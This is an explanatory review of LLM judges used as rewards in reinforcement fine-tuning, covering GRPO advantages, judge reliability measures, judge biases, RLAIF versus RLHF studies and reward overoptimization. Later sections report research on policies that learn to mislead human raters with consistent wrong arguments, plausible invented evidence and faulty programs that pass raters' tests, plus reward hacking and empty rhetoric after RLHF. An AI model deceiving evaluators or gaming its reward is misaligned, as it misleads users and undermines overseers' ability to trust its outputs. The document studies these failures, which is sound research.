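# LLM judges as rewards in reinforcement fine-tuning: does a more reliable judge train a policy people prefer?

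## How a judge's verdict becomes a training reward

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage of training for a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model in training the policy and the score the reward. The policy gets no correct answers to copy, so what it learns depends on the differences between scores, and therefore on the procedure that produces them.

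For some tasks, a short program can score the policy's output by comparing the last line of a solution with an answer key or by running code against a set of tests. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) lists proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most of alignment as tasks where no such program exists. For these, developers have usually used a reward model, which they train on people's choices between pairs of answers so that it gives any answer a single score. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The grader can also be an LLM judge, which is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. When a model rather than a person supplies the preferences or scores, the approach is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

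The idea that a more reliable judge should train a better policy combines three claims: that the judge matches the gold standard (the yardstick an experiment treats as correct) on a fixed set of answers collected before training, that it still matches once the policy starts to write differently, and that people prefer the final policy. An experiment can settle one of these without settling the others.

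Developers already use LLM judges to train large commercial models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report on its latest model family, describes keeping rule-based checkers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped the single-number reward model. Its engineers wrote training data around rubrics, which are lists of criteria, and had a "generative reward model" grade the policy's work against them. The policy itself acts as this grader, and reinforcement learning trains its writing and judging together. DeepSeek reports that this approach gives robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations.

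Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 also grades its own outputs. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a joint reinforcement learning stage with real and synthetic environments. A tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean explains how the grading works. On subjective tasks such as creative writing, K2 compares pairs of its own outputs under rubrics that mix broad values, such as clarity, with strict prohibitions, such as no praise at the start of an answer. Training keeps updating this critic with results from tasks that have exact checkers, so that what it learns there may carry over to tasks without one. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the judge for the successor model, which the company presented in *Kimi K3* (2026), writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates in a tournament of two-way comparisons. They add that none of these three reports states whether the judge's scores are calibrated,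 that is, whether answers with a score of 0.8 are good about 80% of the time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in the training of GLM-5 and Qwen3, and notes that developers often document such practices only in part.

### One training step

DeepSeek's engineers and many academic groups train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Agnihotri and Kapoor's run is a typical small one. At each step, the software draws 32 prompts, and the policy, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, writes eight answers to each. It samples at random from its own probabilities so that the answers differ. The judge scores all 256 answers, giving 25,600 verdicts over 100 steps, each on an answer the policy wrote as it was at that step.

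The eight answers to one prompt form a response group. GRPO does not use their raw scores. It converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean score and $s$ is its standard deviation. An answer's advantage is positive if it scores above the mean and negative if it scores below. The update changes the parameters to raise or lower each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, with a cap on how far a single step can go. Every word in an answer shares the same advantage, so when an answer scores above the mean, the update also reinforces any false sentence in it.

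A second force pulls the policy back toward the model it started from. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives an objective with two parts, a reward and a charge for drift. In compact form, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest value of

$$J(\pi) = \text{mean}(r^*) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The reward $r^*$ stands for what people actually want. In practice the judge's score takes its place. The second term contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved. To compute it, one divides the probability that the policy gives to an answer by the probability that the reference model gives to it, takes the logarithm, and averages over the policy's answers. The factor $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

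That penalty can be very small. Agnihotri and Kapoor set $\beta$ to 0.001. If the policy makes each word of a 1,000-word answer 1% more probable than the starting model did, the logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole answer is about 10. The penalty is then about 0.01, on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. A penalty this small slows drift only a little, so the judge's score determines nearly all of how the policy changes.

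### One group in numbers, with and without an error

Suppose the prompt asks why antibiotics do not cure a cold, and the judge scores each of eight answers out of ten. Answer H is the worst because, although long and fluent, it is based on a made-up clinical trial. A careful judge gives it 3, but a judge that doesn't notice the trial is made up gives it 9 and gives the other seven answers the same scores as the careful judge.

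| Answer | Correct score | Advantage | Score with one error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1.67 | 8 | +1.12 |
| B | 7 | +1.00 | 7 | +0.48 |
| C | 6 | +0.33 | 6 | −0.16 |
| D | 6 | +0.33 | 6 | −0.16 |
| E | 5 | −0.33 | 5 | −0.80 |
| F | 5 | −0.33 | 5 | −0.80 |
| G | 4 | −1.00 | 4 | −1.44 |
| H | 3 | −1.67 | 9 | +1.76 |

With correct scores, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The undeserved 9 raises the mean to 6.25 and the standard deviation to 1.56. H now has the largest advantage in the group and receives slightly more than half of the total upward push. The wrong score also changes what the policy learns from the other seven answers. C and D keep their scores but fall below the average, so the update makes them less probable, and A loses a third of its advantage.

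Other mistakes have no effect on training. If the judge scores every answer two points too low, the mean also drops by two and the advantages stay the same. If it spreads its scores twice as widely, dividing by $s$ cancels the difference. GRPO uses only the order of the scores for one prompt's answers and the relative distances between them.

The division has its own cost, though. In a group where seven answers get 6 and one gets 7, the standard deviation is only 0.33, and the lone 7 earns an advantage of 2.65, more than anything in the table. That one point may be a fluke. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves the division out, and there the same answer would get 0.875. (If all eight scores tie, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing.)

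Benchmark papers often find that two judges differ in the level of their scores but agree on the ranking, and all this changes how one should read that result. In *OneDayAgent* (2026), which presents a system for long autonomous tasks, a newer Gemini model scored a run at 77.27% and an older one scored the same run at 80.39%, partly because the newer judge checked that files existed instead of relying on the agent's claim to have made them. *RubricAtlas* (2026) compares two judges on 989 research reports by ten AI agents. One judge scored 8.0 points lower on average, yet the two rankings of the agents nearly matched (Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation with a maximum of 1, was 0.87).

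A uniform 8-point offset would do no harm in GRPO. But those rankings compare whole systems by their averages over nearly a hundred tasks, while a response group holds eight answers from one model to one prompt, which differ far less. A benchmark can also rely on averages, which are less noisy than the individual scores used in training. When the researchers reran one of the *RubricAtlas* judges with slightly shorter wording for some criteria, they estimated a standard deviation of 4.1 points for a single report and 0.42 for a 98-task mean.

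### Single scores, comparisons and rubrics

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of LLM judges, sorts judging setups by how many answers the judge receives at once and by whether it returns a score, a ranking or a selection.

In the simplest setup, the judge sees one answer and returns one number. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge is given a mathematics problem and the policy's answer, and asked whether the final result is correct. The reward is the probability it assigns to "correct". The judge is fast because it generates no text, but scoring 256 answers still took 146 of the 340 seconds in a training step. Other judges write an assessment before giving the number. In both cases, the judge grades each answer without seeing the other seven, so nothing keeps its scale consistent from one answer to the next.

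Pairwise comparison needs no scale. *Teach-to-Reason* (2026) applies it to questions about chest X-ray reports. The judge receives the report, the question, the correct answer and two chains of reasoning, and must pick the better chain, with no ties allowed. An answer's reward can then be the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, each answer is compared with seven others, so one mistaken comparison changes its win rate by a seventh, whereas a mistaken single score can be off by the full range of the scale, as answer H's was. But pairwise comparison takes many more calls to the judge. Eight answers make 28 pairs, which take 56 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

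A rubric breaks the verdict into smaller questions. *RankBuffer* (2026) used a language model to write three to five criteria for each prompt before training, each with a weight from 1 to 5. The model worked from seven existing answers ranked by quality, and the criteria stayed fixed throughout training. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) samples eight answers per prompt in its training runs, uses GPT-4.1-mini to judge each answer on each criterion separately, and combines the results into the reward. The simplest way to combine them is to take the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 7 out of 10. If the judge wrongly fails it on the first, it gets 2. Rubrics make each judgment easier, but a mistake on a heavily weighted criterion can still move the score by half the scale, and a quality that no criterion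 covers earns nothing.

Some of the reward comes from the software between the judge and the update. The judge in *Teach-to-Reason* must return its verdict in a fixed format. If it breaks that format on a yes/no task, the program searches the text for a marked "no" and records a yes if it finds none. A garbled verdict therefore usually counts as a pass, which would raise the reward for any answer that tends to garble the judge's output.

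### Measures of reliability

For example, a judge might grade 1,000 answers, of which 100 are good by the gold standard, and accept 90 of the good ones and 90 of the 900 bad ones. It then accepts 90% of good answers (its true-positive rate) and 10% of bad answers (its false-positive rate), and 90% of all its verdicts are right (its accuracy).

A judge that rejects everything would also be right 90% of the time, and half of the answers that the first judge accepts are bad. If the policy improves until 500 of 1,000 answers are good, and both error rates stay the same, accuracy is still 90%, but only one accepted answer in ten is bad. The same judge therefore gives a much more reliable reward late in training than early on, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

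The Matthews correlation coefficient corrects for such lopsided mixtures. It depends on two gaps: the true-positive rate (TPR) minus the false-positive rate (FPR), and the share of good answers among those the judge accepts, $g_a$, minus the share among those it rejects, $g_r$. For a judge that does at least as well as chance, it is the square root of their product:

$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,(g_a - g_r)}$$

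A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation of 1, and a judge no better than chance has 0. On the original 1,000 answers, the first judge gets 0.62, and the judge that rejects everything gets 0 by convention. Which judge looks best can depend on the measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) compares four judges on 517 attempts by Matthews correlation, agreement with one another and other measures, and no judge scores best on every measure.

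Agreement between two judges, or between a judge and a person, needs a similar correction. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to its usual proportion of verdicts:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

*RubricAtlas* includes negative criteria, which describe faults in a report. Out of 25,164 chances to mark such a fault, one judge did so 262 times and the other 151 times. They agreed on 99.0% of the verdicts, but two judges that assigned the same numbers of marks at random would agree on about 98.4%, so kappa is only 0.39. The figures imply that the second judge also marked roughly 80 of the 262 faults the first one marked. If a policy's reward depended on such a criterion, most of the penalties would depend on which judge was used.

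Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of judges and to graded scores. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of automated safety audits, had the same three judges score the same transcripts on two criteria. Alpha was between 0.63 and 0.75 for how far a model had misbehaved, but it never rose above 0.15 for how realistic the test scenario looked, and once fell to −0.04. Reliability therefore depends on the question as well as the judge, so high agreement on one criterion is little evidence of high agreement on another.

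For judges that return a graded score, the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the AUC, which makes it the measure closest to what GRPO uses. However, researchers normally calculate it by pooling answers to different prompts, while GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. The judge in Agnihotri and Kapoor's run had an AUC of 0.956 over all the answers in training. In groups with exactly one correct answer among the eight, it scored that answer highest 59.3% of the time, well above the 12.5% expected by chance but lower than the pooled AUC might lead one to expect.

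Calibration is how closely a judge's scores match the actual share of good answers. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort scores into bins, commonly ten, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of good answers, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. A judge that gave 0.1 to each of the original 1,000 answers would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for telling good answers from bad. For this reason Agnihotri and Kapoor also report the Brier score, the average squared distance between the score and the outcome (1 for good, 0 for bad), which gets worse when scores are poorly calibrated or fail to separate good answers from bad. Standard GRPO discards much of the information in calibrated scores because it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. The variant without the division preserves the size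 of the differences between scores, so scores of 0.6 and 0.5 move the policy less than scores of 0.95 and 0.1.

Finally, repeatability is how often a judge returns the same verdict on the same answer. A repeatable judge isn't necessarily accurate. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines numbers in papers by AI research agents, each of two judges agreed with itself on at least 93% of the individual checks when it graded a paper again. But on the main test, one judge passed 12 of 30 papers and the other passed 6. In *RealCADBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-aided design, two runs of the judge Doubao ranked six systems identically, but the rank correlation between that order and GPT-5.5's was only 0.60. Kimi K2.6 was slightly less repeatable but agreed with GPT-5.5 on 14 of 15 pairs of systems. Agreement with GPT-5.5 doesn't prove accuracy either, because two judges can make the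 same mistake.

### Biases that judges share

A judge's random errors push the policy in different directions from group to group, but a bias pushes it the same way every time. A bias toward length, for example, can act in every group because every group has a longest answer. Song describes the best-known biases: LLM judges favor longer answers, the first answer in a pair, and text from their own model family. Each bias has a partial remedy, such as a correction for length or a judge from a different family. For order, Li and colleagues describe the common practice of calling the judge twice with the answers swapped and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict. *Teach-to-Reason* only randomizes the positions, which turns the bias into noise but does not remove it. The order of the verdict options can matter even when the judge sees a single answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor ask about "correct"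 and "incorrect" in both orders and average the results; without such averaging, a conventional judge in their comparison lost 5.4 points of accuracy on one benchmark and 8.8 on another. Family preference does not always appear. In *RealCADBench*, Kimi K2.6 ranked GPT-5.5 first and Kimi K3, from its own family, second or third, although six systems are too few to rule the bias out.

### What "preference-aligned" can mean

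The reward $r^*$ in Song's objective reflects human preferences, and nobody can compute it, so every claim that training made a policy more preference-aligned relies on a substitute measure. The most direct is a blind comparison, in which people choose between two policies' answers without knowing which is which. Many experiments have another LLM choose instead and report the trained policy's win rate, the share of prompts on which the LLM picks that policy's answer. Others report accuracy on problems with an answer key, which is solid evidence of correctness but doesn't show whether people prefer the new answers.

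A win rate judged by an LLM is cheap and easy to repeat, and it may well track human preference, but it doesn't measure that preference directly. The judge used for evaluation often has the same biases as the judge used for training. If the training judge rewarded length too much, the policy has learned to write long answers, and an evaluator that also favors length will count this as an improvement. Using a different model as evaluator helps only to the extent that its errors are different. Any earlier check of the evaluator against people also used earlier answers. Training has since moved the policy toward the kinds of answers judges reward, where their verdicts are most likely to differ from people's.

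Human preference also varies between raters. Song notes that raters often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits how much a policy can learn from any reward. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, reports a mean kappa of 0.43 between pairs of experts. The benchmark's LLM judge agreed with the expert panel on 78.0% of items, a kappa of 0.54. The judge's kappa may be higher because a panel's joint verdict is steadier than any one member's, and so easier to match, rather than because the judge understood the plans better than the experts did. The same model's kappa fell to 0.46 when its instructions used softer grading rules. When an experiment reports that people prefer a policy, it matters how many people judged each answer and how often they agreed.

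## AI feedback compared with human feedback

RLAIF began as an attempt to make a chat assistant harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic took a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The model criticized and rewrote each reply according to a written principle, and a fresh model learned to imitate the rewrites. This model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model acting as judge picked the less harmful one under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

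The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats two questions about RLAIF as central: how well the AI judge's preferences match people's, and how the judge's bias affects the policy. Anthropic used AI preferences only for harmlessness. It trained one reward model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from the judge and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people.

Bai and colleagues tested language models as judges on 438 pairs of answers, having already decided which answer in each pair was better. Larger models chose correctly more often, and writing out their reasoning first made them more accurate still. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on human choices. But judges that reasoned first gave their choices probabilities close to 100%, and policies trained on these labels gave extreme answers.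 The researchers got better behavior by restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. The policy's behavior therefore depended on the confidence of the labels as well as the accuracy of the judge.

Crowdworkers then talked to two models at a time and picked the better answer at each turn. Their roughly 18,000 choices determined each model's Elo score, a rating calculated from wins and losses. Among equally helpful models, those trained with AI feedback scored higher on harmlessness than those trained with human labels for harm.

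The test's design favored AI feedback, though. The human labels came from an earlier project, in which workers often rewarded evasive replies such as a flat refusal to discuss the subject. For the new test, Anthropic told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. As Bai and colleagues point out, raters therefore penalized the human-feedback policy for evasiveness that the earlier workers had rewarded. Their result is good evidence that developers can change a policy's behavior by rewriting a short list of principles, but weaker evidence that a model labels harm better than people do. They also found that too much training made the policy harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to most hostile prompts.

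### The same training with human and AI labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), from Google, made a cleaner comparison by keeping the training procedure nearly the same and changing who supplied the preferences. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The policy was PaLM 2 Extra-Small (XS), and the labeler was PaLM 2 Large (L), a much bigger model from the same family. For each pair of answers, the labeler gave the probability that each was the better one. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on the original human labels, then trained a policy against each.

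Lee and colleagues measured the labeler's reliability as static agreement, the share of existing pairs on which it preferred the same answer as the human rater. With the best prompt for each task, agreement was 78.0% for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. An earlier study estimated that people agree with each other on 73–77% of the summary pairs. Comparing the two summary figures probably overstates the labeler's reliability, because Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the human rater felt confident, and these are presumably easier.

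Changes to the prompt usually moved agreement with people by a point or two, and not always upward. For summaries, a plain question gave 76.1%, and detailed instructions with written reasoning gave 78.0%. Detailed instructions with eight worked examples gave only 69.8%. Averaging the verdicts from 16 samples of reasoning also lowered agreement, to 72.8% at the most random setting. The labeler's size mattered more. PaLM 2 Small agreed with people on 73.8% of the pairs and XS on 62.7%. One likely reason is that XS often chose by position. On 56% of pairs, it picked the same position after the answers were swapped, compared with 18% for L.

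For the final test, people ranked answers from several policies without ties. Three raters judged each set, and their rankings agreed reasonably well (Kendall's W, which has a maximum of 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7). For summaries, the results against the starting model, which had learned from Reddit users' own summaries, were as follows:

| Source of the reward | Labeler's agreement with people | Win rate over starting model | Win rate adjusted for length |
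|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels (RLHF) | – | 73% | 61% |
| Labels from PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 71% | 59% |
| Labels from PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scores from PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% (as a labeler) | 74% | 65% |

When raters compared the RLHF policy directly with the one trained on PaLM 2 L's labels, each won half the time. Results were similar for helpful dialogue, with win rates of 64% for human labels and 63% for AI labels, and no significant difference when the two policies were compared directly. For harmless dialogue, raters marked 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers as harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model.

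The last column of the table estimates win rates at equal length, because training made the summaries longer and raters tend to prefer longer answers. Summaries from the two main trained policies averaged just over 160 characters, against 132 for the starting model. Lee and colleagues modelled how the length ratio affected people's choices and used this to correct the win rates. The correction cut RLAIF's win rate from 71% to 59%, and RLHF's fell by the same amount. AI labels therefore still look about as good as human ones, but the benefit of either is much smaller than it appears without the correction. On a fourth dataset, of Stanford human preferences, neither method gave a meaningful improvement after the correction.

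AI labels were also cheaper, at an estimated $0.06 per comparison against $0.67 for human labels. Training on both kinds of label together did no better than training on human labels alone.

### Labeler agreement and the quality of the policy

Lee and colleagues expected a labeler that agrees more with people to produce a better policy, and they trained two summarization policies to test this. PaLM 2 L produced the labels for both, using the plain prompt for the first (76.1% agreement) and the detailed prompt with reasoning for the second (78.0%). Raters preferred the second policy 59% of the time, or about 55% after the correction for length, which is a large effect for a difference of less than two points in agreement.

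In the experiment with the small labeler, by contrast, replacing L with XS lowered agreement by 15 points, but the win rate over the starting model fell by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant, and the length-adjusted rate did not fall. The two prompts differed by 2 points in agreement and by 4 points in the same win rate (67% against 63%). The 15-point agreement gap therefore had about the same effect on the policy as the 2-point gap.

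Chance may explain much of this. Each comparison used only one policy per condition, and results varied between rounds of rating: the length-adjusted win rate for RLHF was 61% in the main comparison and 67% in another. The kind of mistakes the small labeler made may also matter. When a labeler picks whichever answer comes first, averaging its judgments over both orders gives a label close to 50–50, from which the reward model learns little but nothing false.

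The more accurate reward model did not always produce the policy people preferred. The reward model trained on plain-prompt labels matched human choices on 77.9% of held-out pairs, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on detailed-prompt labels, but people preferred the policy trained with the detailed-prompt model. On all three tasks, reward models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels, but none produced a clearly better policy, and the one for harmlessness produced a worse policy. Lee and colleagues conclude that the way to find out whether a reward model is useful is to train a policy with it and have people judge the result.

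These agreement figures all come from fixed sets of answers. The researchers did not measure how often the labelers or reward models agreed with people on the answers the policies wrote during training. An LLM also had some influence on every final policy, including the RLHF one, because the researchers chose each policy from four saved versions using the LLM's verdicts and their own reading of a dozen examples.

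### Scoring answers directly during training

In the standard method, the reward model learns from answers that the policy might have written before training, so it can become out of date as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues therefore tried leaving it out. In their direct version, the LLM scores each new answer during reinforcement learning, as the judges in most current GRPO experiments do. The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, and the software reads the probability of each possible score and takes the average:

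$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. If the judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the average is 7.4. The average preserves small differences that a single whole number would hide. The software then rescales it to run from −1 to 1.

PaLM 2 XS, the judge, had been the least reliable of the three models as a labeler, but the policy it scored directly had the highest win rate in the table. Raters preferred this policy's summaries to those of the policy trained on XS's labels 60% of the time (56% after correcting for length). The researchers suggest that it did better because the reward didn't go out of date and because nothing was lost in passing the judge's preferences on to a reward model. The experiment doesn't isolate either effect, and it also had the judge score summaries one at a time instead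 of comparing them. XS's 62.7% agreement was measured on comparisons, so it may be a poor guide to the quality of its scores.

On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model with the same parameters, yet raters preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. A judge therefore doesn't need to be stronger than the policy to improve it, at least on a task where recognizing a good answer may be easier than writing one.

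### Learning from the judge's answers instead

When the judge is stronger, a simpler option is to have it write answers and train the policy to copy them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, compared this with learning from the judge's preferences. They noticed that popular open models had first copied answers from GPT-3.5 and then learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4. The improvement in the second stage might therefore come from using a stronger model rather than from learning from preferences.

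The RLAIF policies were first trained to copy GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts, then trained on GPT-4's or Claude's preferences on the rest. The second step used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each stored pair more probable relative to the other, without a reward model or new answers during training. This step usually raised the win rate against an older GPT-3 model by more than 10 points over copying GPT-3.5 alone. But policies trained only to copy the answers of the judge (GPT-4 or Claude) did as well or better for every base model tested. When the judge supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preference step added little or nothing.

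This is surprising because the same model, with the same prompt, supplied the training preferences and judged the final answers, which favored RLAIF. Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a toy problem with 100 possible actions. If a weak policy rarely tries a good action, a judge can usually choose only among mediocre ones, while a policy that copies a good teacher learns the good actions immediately. The base model also mattered a great deal. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when trained on preferences over its own answers and 68.5% when trained on preferences over Llama 7B's. Llama 7B stayed below 48% with either set.

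An experiment therefore needs a second baseline, a policy trained to copy the judge's answers, before it can attribute a better policy to a better judge. Lee and colleagues had no such baseline for PaLM 2 L. Copying explains their self-judging policy less well, since that policy had no stronger model to learn from. Sharma and colleagues' result also applies most directly to DPO on stored pairs. In GRPO, the policy keeps producing new answers, and the judge can reward better ones once the policy starts to find them.

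### What LLM evaluators reward

Sharma and colleagues' win rates measure only the preferences of GPT-4 or Claude, because no people took part in the evaluation. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined what such verdicts measure. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with a baseline's, and asked the judge for an overall preference and separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness.

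Across the tested models, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score for four judges, against 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. These correlations don't prove that style caused the verdicts, because the judge supplied all the scores and its overall verdict may have influenced its style score. A second experiment tested the effect of style more directly by altering one model's answers and having a judge score them again. A sarcastic tone lowered the model's score by 96%, while changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. The comparison is a little uneven, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and the false fact only part of it. Still, a user would probably prefer a correct answer to a polite but wrong one, even if the correct answer was rude.

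Training can widen the gap between the judge's scores and other measures of quality. Feuer and colleagues applied DPO to three models already trained to follow instructions. For one of them, the judge's score rose from 18.0 to 40.8 and the safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9, but accuracy on world-knowledge tests fell from 23.6% to 21.8%. The other two also scored higher with the judge and lower on world knowledge.

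People's preferences don't measure knowledge either. The LLM judge's ranking of eight leading models correlated well (0.81) with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The human votes correlated at 0.65 and 0.68 with two collections of tests with known answers, while the LLM judge's ranking correlated at only 0.51 and 0.40. The judge reproduced much of what people prefer, but less of the part of their preferences that correlates with correctness. These figures are rough because they come from only eight models.

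### When human raters accept wrong answers

Human raters can also be wrong about a policy, and training may make their mistakes more frequent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, or to write programs. Both tasks had known answers. People then judged whether each output was correct, with three minutes for an argument and ten for a program. The 35 raters for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten for programming were students with Python experience. Raters earned more for correct decisions.

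The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on human verdicts about similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had also relied on simple tests. The correlation between this reward and the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

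| Reward | Change in human approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, according to the figures in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The raters remained careful, using the full three minutes on the reading task and writing slightly more tests for the trained policy's programs. But the trained policy's wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

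Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a perfect reward, based on the known correct answers. Correctness improved and the false-positive rate rose far less, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did not reward good explanations, and raters often said they were unsure. A fully accurate reward for correctness can therefore make a policy right more often without making people approve of it much more.

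Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far the main result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims, though they call this evidence "not comprehensive" in a forum version of their critique. If they are right, the study still shows that a policy can mislead attentive raters, but it gives little evidence of how often standard RLHF produces such a policy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some separate support for the concern. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, a 48% increase. The model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements on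 a test with marketplace questions.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which people and LLM judges blindly compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. The majority verdict of four LLM judges favored the trained policy on 63.3% of prompts and the original model on 13.3%. The human majority favored the trained policy on 50.7% and the original on 8.7%, with ties on the other 41% or so. Excluding ties, the trained policy won about 83% of the time with the LLM judges and 85% with people. Both groups therefore preferred the trained policy, but people more often saw no difference. The human raters were not experts, and the paper describes the small test as a diagnostic check. Because the test compared only one trained policy with its starting point, it cannot show whether a more reliable judge would have turned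 more of the ties into wins.

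## Reward-model accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

To test whether a more reliable judge trains a better policy, researchers need many policies, each trained on a reward of known reliability, and a trusted way to compare them. Having people judge that many policies is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with trained reward models, often with another model in place of the people. Reliability in these experiments usually means accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the gold standard.

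### A gold reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) devised the setup that several later experiments copy. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as a "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded its gold score throughout. Using the gold model let them check quality at every stage, which would have taken an enormous number of judgments from human raters.

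Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the predecessor of GRPO. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's parameters unchanged and selects the answer with the highest proxy score from $n$ answers the policy generates. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell, which they call overoptimization.

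The fall followed a regular curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. The gold reward is then approximately

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how strongly the curve bends down. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one that sets the KL penalty.) For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward equals $\beta d$. Because $\beta$ is in the exponent, small changes in it can move the peak a lot. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak comes at a distance of 4.5 and a reward of 1.8. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.35 moves it to a distance of 6.4 and a reward of 2.2.

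In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so a policy could train longer against a larger proxy before its quality dropped. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

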